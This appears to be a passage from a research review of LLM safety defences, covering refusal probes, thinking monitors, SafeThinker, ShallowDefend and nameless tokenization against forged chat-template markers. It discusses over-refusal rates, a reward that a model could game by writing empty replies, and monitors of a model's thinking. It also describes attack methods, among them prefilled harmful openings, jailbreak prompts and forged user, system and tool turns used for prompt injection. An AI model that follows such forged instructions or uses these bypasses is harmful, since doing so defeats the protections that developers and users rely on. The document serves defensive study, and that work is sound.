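Zhang and colleagues developed Any-Depth Alignment, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It relies on their finding that a model often refuses again when the markers that open an assistant's turn appear in the middle of a harmful reply. At regular intervals, the method makes a temporary copy of the text so far, adds these markers to it, and uses the copy in one of two ways.

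In the version called rethinking, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the markers. If they contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the original continue.

The other version uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at one of the inserted markers. If a is that activity, written as a list of numbers, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

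σ(w · a + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model doesn't have to write anything, and the software stops the reply if the probe classifies it as harmful.

Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 30,000 conversations, two thirds of them harmless. They took readings every 25 tokens up to token 500, which gave 600,000 examples. On new conversations, probes that read the inserted markers were almost always right, and they were more accurate than probes that read the last ordinary token in every model family. Other markers from the start of the assistant's turn also worked well, but a line break was much less useful.

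In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart immediately after the user's request. As the reply grew, they became easier to tell apart at the inserted markers but harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token. The model's internal activity therefore seems to contain more evidence of harm as the reply continues, and the markers make that evidence easy to read.

This near-perfect accuracy may be somewhat inflated. A jailbroken GPT model wrote the harmful replies used for training, while the harmless replies came from other collections, so a probe could partly learn to recognise a writing style. The same GPT model also wrote the harmful openings used to test the defence. But the probe also worked on harmful text that the tested models wrote themselves after jailbreak prompts, so style can't be the whole explanation.

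### Results by depth, and the cost

The next table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused or a defence flagged its reply after 500 harmful tokens. Each range covers four sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | Refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% |
| Training on safety recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier | 91.0–94.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate safety classifier | 95.6–99.6% |
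| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100.0% |

Safety recovery examples use harmful openings of at most 100 tokens, so a refusal rate of about half after 500 tokens is better than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that training on these examples only moves the point of failure further into the reply. The probe stayed close to 100% at every depth they tested, up to 2,500 tokens, on all the models with public weights.

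Rethinking depends more on how readily the model refuses. It kept Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate at 90% or higher even after 2,500 harmful tokens. It worked less well on a DeepSeek-R1 model, although the probe still detected nearly all the harmful text.

The difference was larger for jailbreak prompts. These are average rates of harmful output over four kinds of attack, each tested on 50 AdvBench requests:

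| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Granite Guardian did slightly better than the probe on four of the five models, so the probe's main advantage here is that it needs less compute. The probe also raised fewer false alarms on Gemma-2, flagging 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 8.6% for Granite Guardian.

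Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and uses 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the reply is, because the software reuses the model's earlier calculations. A separate classifier must reread the text, which took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token reply. With a check every 100 tokens, a 3,500-token reply would need 35 probe checks, which would take about 0.9 seconds if they ran one after another. Rethinking on the same schedule could make the model write up to 20% more tokens. In either version, the user may see some harmful text before the next check.

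Later fine-tuning weakened the probe in some cases. After 1,000 steps of training on harmless instructions, it still caught over 99% of replies with 100 harmful tokens prefilled. But the success rate of one kind of jailbreak prompt against the probe on Gemma-2 rose from 2% to between 34% and 50%. A probe that resists long prefilled openings may therefore still be vulnerable to jailbreak prompts.

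Any-Depth Alignment also depends on template markers. Like thinking tags, these strongly affect what a model does next, but here the effect helps the defender. The software must be able to insert the markers, and the researchers chose a particular marker and layer for each model, so a new template would probably need a new probe. Someone running their own copy of the model can remove the checks.

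Outside users of a hosted model usually can't use the probe because they can't read the model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues tested rethinking on Claude Sonnet 4 by adding another assistant message. Recent Claude models reject conversations that end with an assistant message, so only Anthropic could now apply the method to them.

### Keeping control near the beginning

*ShallowDefend* instead uses shallowness as a defence. If a short passage near the start determines the rest of the reply, the defender can have the model state an explicit decision there. The model first assesses what the user wants, then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. The method targets attacks spread over several turns, in which each message looks harmless by itself.

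The training conversations come from requests already known to be harmful or harmless. A simple rule can therefore give the reward:

R = 1 if the decision is correct and the reply isn't empty, and R = 0 otherwise.

Without the condition about empty replies, a model could earn the reward on harmful conversations by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing. A second version uses a language model to judge the reply and also allows replies that redirect the user to something safe.

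The average in this table covers five sets of multi-turn attacks, including the human-written ones shown separately. XSB, like XSTest, measures needless refusals.

| Model | Reward | Safe replies, average | Safe replies, human-written attacks | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
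| Llama-3.1-8B | Judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The trained models are much safer, but three of the four refused at least half of the harmless requests in XSB.

The decision seems to matter most. When the researchers removed it from the Llama version but kept the assessment, safety against human-written attacks fell below that of the undefended model. Removing the assessment did much less damage. In another test, they wrote the decision for the model. A decision to refuse made even the untrained models safe every time. A decision to comply made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models remained far safer than those. Training had therefore also changed how the models replied after the decision.

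The researchers then wrote a decision to refuse, followed by the first tokens of a harmful reply. A few of these harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually, but training helped Qwen3 only slightly. These results agree with Lyu and colleagues' finding that an early refusal doesn't reliably control what follows once someone else can write in the reply. *ShallowDefend* excludes this kind of attack by assuming that attackers control only the user's messages.

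### Combining an early check with recovery training

Fang and colleagues combine several methods in SafeThinker. A small classifier estimates the probabilities that a request is harmful or safe, and treats the request as uncertain if the two probabilities differ by 0.7 or less. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal. Apparently safe ones go to a second copy of the model, trained on safety recovery examples.

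For uncertain requests, the original model and the second copy work together. The software compares the probabilities they give to a shared set of likely tokens. If these are very different, it uses the second copy's first choice. Otherwise, it combines them as

0.2 × P_original + 0.8 × P_second.

It does this for only the first two tokens after the existing text, so this part of the system also relies on a good start to guide the rest of the output.

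The rates of harmful output after prefilling were:

| System | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, SafeThinker | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, second copy alone | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no defence | 32.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SafeThinker | 11.5% | 13.6% | 12.4% |

SafeThinker's protection hardly changed with the length of the opening, but all three lengths tested were within the range used in training. Fang and colleagues describe the system as robust throughout the reply, which a test with at most 40 harmful tokens can't establish.

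The second copy alone resisted prefilling better than the full system did. The other parts helped mainly against jailbreak prompts. For example, an attack that uses nested fictional scenarios got harmful output from the second copy 6.6% of the time and never from the full system. For a developer worried only about short prefilled openings, recovery training would be simpler and more effective.

### Which attacks each design covers

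The right design depends on what an attacker can change:

| Attack | Worst-position training | Any-Depth probe | *ShallowDefend* | SafeThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jailbreak prompt | Strong on one model | Strong | Not the main test | Mostly strong |
| Attack over several turns | Not tested | Not tested | Strong on scripted attacks, weaker on human-written ones | Not tested |
| Harmful opening | Weaker as it gets longer | Strong up to 2,500 tokens | Outside its assumptions | Good up to 40 tokens |
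| Harmful text after a refusal | Strong | Not tested | Weak to moderate | Not tested |
| Changes to the surrounding software | Remains in the weights | Attacker can remove it | Attacker can remove the instructions it uses | Attacker can remove it |

If users can send only text, it is reasonable to concentrate safety training on whether the model refuses at the start of its reply. But the model has limited evidence at that point. Zhang and colleagues' probe results suggest that some harmful conversations look much like harmless ones until the reply is under way. A model trained this way could then fail to correct a wrong decision made at the start.

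If callers can write part of the reply, the model or the surrounding software needs to respond to harmful text wherever it appears. The Any-Depth probe is the best-supported defence for long passages, and it should also work after a partial refusal because it reads markers placed after all the text so far. If someone runs published weights without the surrounding software, only worst-position training remains, and an attacker could still try to remove its effect by fine-tuning.

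A defence could also combine an early decision with later checks. The *ShallowDefend* models still gave unsafe replies to 25% to 42% of the human-written attacks. Running a probe on those replies would show how many a later check could catch.

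## Whether restoring the thinking makes a model safer

Thinking recovery alignment trains a model to reopen its thinking, regardless of what the thinking contains. This should usually help on mathematics problems, but on harmful requests it helps only if thinking makes the model more likely to refuse. Some models refuse more reliably when they think, but others refuse much less often.

### Training models to reason about safety

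In 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. They gave a reasoning model the rules along with a request, and a second model, also given the rules, selected the best replies. They then fine-tuned the model on these replies with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall them while thinking, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that its models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests.

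Kim and colleagues point out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the procedure, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from the thinking. A follow-up, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model and uses that attribution to improve safety while the model is running.

Kim and colleagues published an open method, TARS, short for "Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety". After a short stage of fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's thinking, they used reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts. Some were harmful, some were harmless, and some were harmless but sounded dangerous. For a harmful prompt, a moderation system scored the answer in several categories of harm. If s is the highest score, the safety reward is

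R = 1 if s < 0.1, and R = 1 − s otherwise.

For a harmless prompt, the reward came from a model that scores how helpful an answer is. When the researchers trained only on harmful prompts instead of a mixture, the replies became very short and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

The TARS paper compared four ways of training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model: TARS, which is reinforcement learning with thinking; the same reinforcement learning without thinking; supervised fine-tuning on thinking; and a form of DPO. TARS gave the best trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Reinforcement learning without thinking came second overall, ahead of supervised fine-tuning with thinking, so adding thinking to the training data wasn't enough by itself.

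TARS also held up fairly well when an attack disrupted the thinking. Against optimised strings aimed at the start of the thinking, only 69% of replies contained an end tag. The model resisted the attack in 93% of replies with an end tag and 84% of those without one. With supervised fine-tuning, the resistance rates were 83% and 79%, respectively.

Kim and colleagues don't report what happens when a TARS model has to answer after an empty thinking block. Their comparison shows the benefit of training with thinking, which may differ from the benefit of thinking about a particular request. TARS models separated attack prompts from harmless ones more clearly before they had written any thinking, so some of the benefit could survive if someone made the model skip its thinking.

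### Turning the thinking off

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested the effect of removing the thinking from six DeepSeek-R1 models that learned to reason by imitating the full-size model. They inserted an empty thinking block before each reply, with nothing monitoring the request. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, the smallest model's share of safe replies rose from 19.2% to 95.2%. The other five models started between 36.4% and 55.3% and rose to 99.7%.

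The scoring favoured the empty block, because Jiang and colleagues judged the thinking and the answer together, and an empty block can't contain anything harmful. They also judged the two parts separately for the DeepSeek-R1 family, including the full-size model:

| StrongREJECT replies | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe thinking | 41.1% | 1.7% |
| Unsafe thinking | 22.4% | 34.8% |

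With normal thinking, 36.5% of the answers were unsafe even when judged alone. After an empty block, at most 4.8% of any model's replies were unsafe. The scoring therefore explains only part of the improvement.

Skipping the thinking is not a complete safety method, though. It removes the reasoning that hard problems need, and Jiang and colleagues do not report testing whether the empty thinking block made models refuse harmless requests. A model that answered harmful requests with useless text would also have counted as safe.

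Their results also show that more thinking can make a model safer. They forced the models to keep thinking by replacing the end tag up to ten times or until the thinking reached 10,000 tokens. Compared with thinking of normal length, this raised the share of safe replies from 19.2% to 31.0% for the smallest model and from 55.3% to 86.9% for the largest. Both models still did better with no thinking at all.

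*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking modes under four kinds of jailbreak. The most useful results come from four small Qwen3 models, because each could run in both modes. Thinking raised the rate of harmful output in 29 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. For Qwen3-8B on AdvBench, the rate rose from 0.8% to 9.2% under optimised strings and from 22.9% to 40.2% under AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreak prompts.

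The AutoDAN figures are almost identical on the two sets of requests, which may be a copying error. Without the second set, thinking still raised the rate in 25 of 28 comparisons. Yang's comparison for DeepSeek-R1 is less informative because it used different models for the non-thinking mode, and differences in their training could explain the results.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, argue that longer thinking makes models easier to disrupt. If A is a model's accuracy on a set of questions and A′ is its accuracy after the researchers add distracting text, their alignment loss rate is

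(A − A′) / A.

They varied the maximum length of the thinking. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on AIME problems placed inside nested scenarios:

| Thinking limit | Original accuracy | Accuracy with distraction | Alignment loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.66% | 28.75% | 9.2% |
| 2,048 tokens | 40.00% | 31.66% | 20.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.16% | 32.91% | 33.1% |

The loss rate more than tripled with thinking, but calling it an "alignment" measure is misleading because the tasks are mathematics problems. Even with the distracting text, the model solved more problems with thinking than without. The rate rose because thinking helped much more on the original problems than on those with the distracting text.

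In a separate test more relevant to safety, Wu and colleagues measured how often models refused harmful requests. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B refused almost every AdvBench request with thinking on or off. Under one attack that disguises the text of a request, it refused 92.3% of requests with thinking off and 57.4% with thinking on. For GLM-4.6, the rates were 95.2% and 70.6%. Two other attacks also worked better on both models when thinking was on, but most of those differences were smaller.

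Wu and colleagues suggest that long thinking competes with the original request for the model's attention. This could explain why models lose track of a request, but it fits poorly with Jiang and colleagues' finding that forcing DeepSeek-R1 models to think longer made them safer.

### What the thought monitor adds

The safety monitor in *To Think or Not to Think* is GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. It checks the request first, then the thinking every 200 tokens. If the request looks risky, the software inserts an empty thinking block. If the thinking becomes risky, the software inserts the tag that ends it.

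The fall in harmful output on StrongREJECT, from 81.47% to 1.92% for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, combines the effect of detecting a risk with the effect of stopping the thinking. Jiang and colleagues' experiment helps separate them, because it stopped the thinking on every request without a monitor:

| DeepSeek-R1 model | Monitor study, before | With monitor | Empty-block study, before | With empty block |
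|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 81.5% | 1.9% | 80.8% | 4.8% |
| 7B | 54.6% | 1.0% | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| 14B | 38.7% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 0.3% |
| 32B | 34.5% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 0.3% |

For the smallest model, stopping the thinking reduced harmful output by 76.0 percentage points, and the complete system reduced it by 79.6 points. The two studies differ in their exact prompts and scoring, so the 3.6-point difference may not come from the monitor. For the larger models, an empty thinking block left almost no harmful output for a monitor to prevent.

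The same pattern appears on WildJailbreak. Harmful output from the smallest model fell from 44% to 6% with the monitor, and from 51.2% to 7.2% with an empty block. Most of the benefit on harmful requests therefore seems to come from stopping the thinking.

The initial check of the request isn't essential. With DeepSeek's revised template, which always opens the thinking, Zhu and colleagues skipped it and monitored only the thinking. The smallest model's rate of harmful output was 1.59%, so stopping after the thinking has begun can also work.

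The monitor's main advantage should be that it lets the model think about harmless questions, whereas an empty thinking block on every request would make the model worse at mathematics. But Zhu and colleagues tested the monitor on harmful requests and don't report how often it interrupts harmless ones. They also don't compare it with a simpler system that returns a fixed refusal whenever the monitor finds a risk, which would not depend on the model to refuse after its thinking stops.

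### Whether the decision comes before the thinking

A model might refuse or comply for reasons already present when it starts to think. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied this in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 harmful requests, chosen to be difficult, and 2,885 harmless ones. Four safety classifiers labelled each final answer as a refusal or not.

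For one experiment, they trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity at the first thinking token, using a larger set of harmless requests. The probe had to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. They measured its performance in two ways:

- AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen compliant reply. Guessing gives 0.5.
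- Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliant replies.

The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 and its balanced accuracy from 76% to 88%. A similar classifier given only the first token's text did little better than guessing. The signal became strong near the end of the user's request, before the model had written anything.

A good early prediction doesn't prove that thinking has no effect. A probe could detect that a request will lead to a certain kind of thinking, which then causes the refusal. Ri and colleagues therefore also cut the thinking short at several points and sampled eight final answers from each. If a share q of the eight are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

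4q(1 − q).

The measure is 0 if all eight answers agree, about 0.44 if seven of the eight are refusals, and 1 if they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 after only the first 20% of the thinking, so most sets of answers were unanimous or nearly so.

The interpretation of this result depends on whether the model resumed thinking after the cut, which is unclear from the description. If it did, the first fifth of the thinking largely determined the outcome. If it answered immediately, the result shows only that the eight answers agreed, and further thinking might have changed them all.

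The most direct test compared each model with its thinking on and off, using 32 replies per request in each mode. The majority decision to comply or refuse stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Thinking made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi comply more often with both types, and made gpt-oss refuse both more often.

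Ri and colleagues also looked for points where the thinking switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of the thinking processes contained such a switch. They sampled 100 answers before and after each switch, and found no statistically significant effect for 71% to 92% of them. Of the switches that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so thinking can change the decision in these models, though it seldom does.

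The researchers then tried nine existing defences, most of which reduced one kind of error but increased the other. For example, adding a short safety reminder at the start of Olmo's thinking reduced compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised needless refusals from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reminder also reduced the number of switches that affected the answer. A model that refuses more often after such a reminder isn't necessarily better at judging requests.

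### The drop in refusal signals before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* that some models seem to abandon a refusal at the end of their thinking. They trained a probe to estimate the probability of refusal and applied it throughout the thinking. In poorly aligned models, this estimate rose on harmful requests, stayed high for much of the thinking, and fell sharply at the tokens that close the thinking block. Better-aligned models from the Qwen3 and Phi families showed little or no drop.

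The probe's high scores may not reflect an intention to refuse. Its training examples of refusals came from harmful requests, and those of normal replies came from ordinary conversations. The probe could therefore have learned to detect harmful topics, which a model can recognise and still comply.

Yin and colleagues' interventions provide stronger evidence. They identified attention heads that lowered the refusal score, and switching off such heads, 3% of the total, reduced the rate of harmful output to below 10%. Part of the model was therefore suppressing refusals at the end of the thinking. Cutting the thinking short also made the refusal score drop less and refusals more common, as Jiang and colleagues' results would suggest.

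They also used the drop to select training data. For each example, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during the thinking, and fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest differences. On JailbreakBench, harmful output from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 32.0% to 5.0%. Training on the full set of 40,000 examples reduced it to 2.5%.

A late drop in the refusal signal is compatible with Ri and colleagues' early prediction. They used a probe to compare requests that a model eventually refused with those it eventually answered, while Yin and colleagues tracked the average signal on harmful requests. The first token could indicate which requests the model will answer, even if the refusal signal on those requests doesn't fall until the thinking ends.

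### What the thinking was trained to do

The studies disagree less if the effect of thinking depends on how a model learned to think. This table summarises the comparisons:

| Model | Training of the thinking | Effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller DeepSeek-R1 models | Imitation of a larger model's reasoning | Much more harmful output than with an empty block |
| gpt-oss-20b | Deliberative alignment, according to OpenAI | More refusals than with thinking off, including needless ones |
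| TARS model | Separate rewards for safety and helpfulness | Better trade-off than the same training without thinking |

Li and colleagues' tests of the larger gpt-oss model also fit this explanation, since prefilled openings produced harmful output only when the model's thinking was off. But these models also differ in size, data and many other ways, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A better test would be to train copies of one model on different kinds of thinking, then run each copy with its thinking on and off.

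*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar explanation. The researchers found that reasoning models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly when asked, but often carried them out anyway. They argue that training on mathematics and programming teaches a model to understand a problem and then solve it, without considering whether it should.

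Results from Jiang and colleagues' training data fit this account. They collected 40,000 replies, with their thinking, from a DeepSeek-R1 model and kept only prompts for which all five sampled replies were safe. Training on these raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe replies on StrongREJECT only from 36.4% to 53.4%. In and colleagues argue that the data kept the old structure even though its content was safe.

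The AltTrain method fine-tunes a model to restate the problem, judge in one sentence whether the request is harmful, and then either stop or continue to solve it. The training set has about 900 harmful requests, where the thinking ends straight after the judgement, and 100 harmless ones, where it continues with DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

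The next table compares AltTrain with DirectRefusal, which replaces the thinking with a statement that the model should not answer. Harmful output is the average over six tests, and the last column is average accuracy in mathematics and programming.

| DeepSeek-R1 model | Training | Harmful output | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 82.2% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 7B | DirectRefusal | 6.8% | 29.2% | 55.8% |
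| 7B | AltTrain, 1,000 examples | 14.3% | 31.6% | 69.5% |
| 7B | AltTrain, 3,000 examples | 10.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| 8B | None | 83.5% | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| 8B | DirectRefusal | 10.6% | 18.8% | 54.1% |
| 8B | AltTrain, 1,000 examples | 4.8% | 14.0% | 59.8% |
| 8B | AltTrain, 3,000 examples | 4.7% | 2.4% | 58.7% |

DirectRefusal prevented more harmful output than AltTrain on the smaller model, so a model doesn't need to assess a request to refuse it. AltTrain's clearer advantage was preserving accuracy, particularly on the smaller model. With 3,000 examples, it also caused few needless refusals.

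The judgement explains only part of the improvement in safety. When In and colleagues removed it from the training data, the rate of harmful output was 31.5% for the smaller model and 15.6% for the larger one. These rates are higher than with the judgement, but far below those of the models without this training.

The number of harmless examples among the 1,000 also had a large effect. With none, both models refused more than 84% of harmless requests. With 500, they refused at most 2%, but harmful output rose to over 73%. A model that had learned to judge requests reliably should depend less on this mix. The results with 3,000 examples suggest that more data can help, but with only 1,000, the models may partly have learned how often to refuse.

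It is also unclear how well the structure works on models whose thinking already includes some safety training. Ri and colleagues tested R1-ACT, a closely related method that also adds a harmfulness assessment. R1-ACT reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 57.0%, but raised compliance in the other three models. For gpt-oss-20b, it rose from 26.5% to 54.6%. Needless refusals increased in all four models. Fine-tuning on a new way of thinking may have weakened gpt-oss-20b's existing safety behaviour.

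For thinking recovery alignment, this means that restoring a DeepSeek-R1 model's ordinary thinking could make it less safe. The smallest model gave unsafe replies to 4.8% of StrongREJECT requests with an empty block and 80.8% with normal thinking. Suppose recovery training reopened the thinking on 28.8% of these requests, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' test, and the reopened thinking had its usual effect. The rate of unsafe replies would then be

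0.712 × 4.8% + 0.288 × 80.8% ≈ 27%.

This is a rough estimate, since Zhu and colleagues didn't test the defence on harmful requests, but it shows why a developer shouldn't use the same kind of thinking in every recovery sample. The restored thinking could be the model's usual working for mathematics problems, while for harmful requests it could begin with an assessment like AltTrain's and end in a refusal. A test of this approach should measure both needless refusals and harmful output, and compare each with the same model's results after an empty block.

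## Keeping ordinary text from acting as a template marker

An agent (a model that uses software tools) reads web pages, emails and tool results in the same sequence of tokens as its instructions. If one of these documents contains text that works as a template marker, the document's author can pass off an instruction as the user's. This is a form of prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model is only supposed to process. If a defence stops the false marker from taking effect, the model doesn't have to recover from it.

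### What gives a marker authority

A model could act on a marker because of its identity, its position or its appearance. The identity is the number reserved for the marker in the vocabulary, together with the vector (a list of values) the model has learned for that number. The position is where the marker occurs in the sequence, such as just before the reply. The appearance is the string of characters a person would see.

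Only identity can prove that the template wrote the marker. Even then, the tokenizer, which turns text into token numbers, must never give a reserved number to text from a message. If E is the tokenizer and C is the set of reserved numbers, the condition is that for every message text t,

E(t) ∩ C = ∅.

Standard tokenizers don't meet this condition. Before splitting text into pieces of words, they replace each marker string with its reserved number, even inside a user's message. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 popular open chat models and found that markers could be forged in all of them.

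The usual remedy is an option that splits marker strings into ordinary tokens, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable to forged markers with it switched on. The share was 84.7% for Qwen tokenizers and 72.2% for DeepSeek's, but zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The option covers only markers the developer has labelled as special, and many developers don't label their thinking tags or the markers around tool calls.

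Someone who can only send text can therefore put real thinking tags into the input of many models. Those tags would be inside a message rather than at the start of the reply. The 2026 studies of forged markers measured whether models followed injected instructions, but did not measure whether they skipped their thinking.

In principle, a model can work out who sent a message from token identity alone, by finding the latest real marker and reading the role that follows it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) that even a two-layer version of the usual language-model architecture can do this. In practice, trained models also rely on less trustworthy signs.

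### Safety that depends on the template

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, pointed out that a chat template binds the model but not the user. A normal prompt has the form

b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂,

where b and e begin and end a turn, r₁ and r₂ name the user and the assistant, and m is the user's message. An attacker can change or omit the markers, or add the first words of a willing reply after r₂, which amounts to prefilling.

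The researchers tested eight models, all of them now old. For three of these, the table shows how often a classifier judged replies to AdvBench requests harmful:

| Change to the prompt | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All markers omitted | 40.4% | 12.7% | 50.0% |
| OpenAI's template used instead | 37.9% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Short willing opening added | 89.4% | 36.4% | 84.2% |

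Llama-3 was almost as safe with OpenAI's template as with its own, but it gave harmful output for half the requests without any markers. Its refusals seem to have depended on some recognisable template being present, not on the exact markers. Without a template, the prompt is just text to continue, and the model may fall back on what it learned before safety training.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that a model's safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered at the fixed markers between the user's message and the reply. Information naturally gathers there because the markers come after the whole request and just before the first word of the reply, but this gives attackers a single weak point. According to the paper, detaching the safety mechanism from the template can reduce the weakness. Any-Depth Alignment instead uses the same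 dependence for defence, by inserting these markers into a harmful reply.

Jiang and colleagues tried to remove the weakness with adversarial training, which adds examples of the attacks to the training data. They fine-tuned Vicuna on 60% of the data and tested it on the rest. After 20 passes, harmful output fell from 89.4% to 1.9% with the short willing opening and from 40.4% to zero with no markers. However, the model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversational helpfulness out of 10, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Stopping after five passes halved this drop, but the willing opening still worked 23.1% of the time.

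Jiang and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as significant. But SafeDecoding, a defence that changes how the model chooses tokens, lowered the score further, to 5.93, and barely affected attacks that used the willing opening. Adversarial training was therefore the better trade-off. The result comes from one small 2023 model, tested on the same kinds of attacks as those in its training data, so it is weak evidence of how much helpfulness current models would lose.

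### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues' method changes how the software builds the model's input and leaves the model itself alone. It has three steps:

1. Copy the tokenizer and empty the table that links marker strings to reserved numbers. The copy still splits ordinary text in the same way.
2. Fill in the template with a placeholder for each message. Wherever the template writes a marker, insert the marker's number directly.
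3. Put the messages back and convert all the remaining text with the copied tokenizer.

The researchers call each marker nameless because it now has a number but no text that can produce it. No message t can produce a reserved number (E(t) ∩ C = ∅), so the defender doesn't need a list of forbidden strings. In a test with 16,415 variations on marker strings, 27.3% produced a reserved number with standard tokenization, 5.1% with the usual option and none with the new method.

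Nameless tokenization also leaves the message intact, whereas a filter deletes or rewrites parts of it. On prompts without an attack, it produced the same tokens as standard tokenization. In another test, models had to copy, identify, count or black out marker strings in a message. They succeeded 59.9% of the time with nameless tokenization, 8.5% with standard tokenization and 2.2% with a filter that deleted the strings.

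The guarantee assumes that only the table can produce a reserved number. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found an exception in Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, which keeps five tool markers in the ordinary part of its vocabulary. For such models, they propose an encoder that discards every split of the text that uses a reserved number, then picks the shortest remaining one. At least one split always remains because the vocabulary includes each possible byte as its own entry.

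To see how much protection this gives, Yang and colleagues hid an instruction to output a fixed code in text that models had to classify or answer questions about. An attack succeeded if the code appeared in the reply. These are averages over five models, except that only two had templates with tool results:

| What came before the instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
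| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Nameless tokenization greatly reduced the success of forged tool results but hardly affected forged user turns. Misspelled markers, which never had reserved numbers, worked about as well as correctly spelled markers encoded without reserved numbers. A marker's appearance therefore mattered much more here than whether it had a reserved number, but this is partly because four of the five models already followed at least 98% of forged user turns made of ordinary tokens, which left little room for improvement. Nearly all of the average difference came from the fifth model, Ministral-3-8B, whose rate fell from 100% to 67.2% with nameless tokenization.

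Forged system turns became more effective on average when their markers lost their reserved numbers. The same text then becomes part of the user's current message, which some models are more likely to follow. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25.7% to 90.9%.

The results were better when the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data and ignore any instructions in it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this warning cut the success rate of plain instructions to about 4%, but forged user turns still worked 98.3% of the time. Adding nameless tokenization reduced the rate for forged turns to 50.0%, and on Ministral it reduced that rate from 99.0% to 23.3%. The larger Gemma-4-31B resisted most attacks with the warning alone, while gpt-oss-20b followed nearly all of them with or without either defence.

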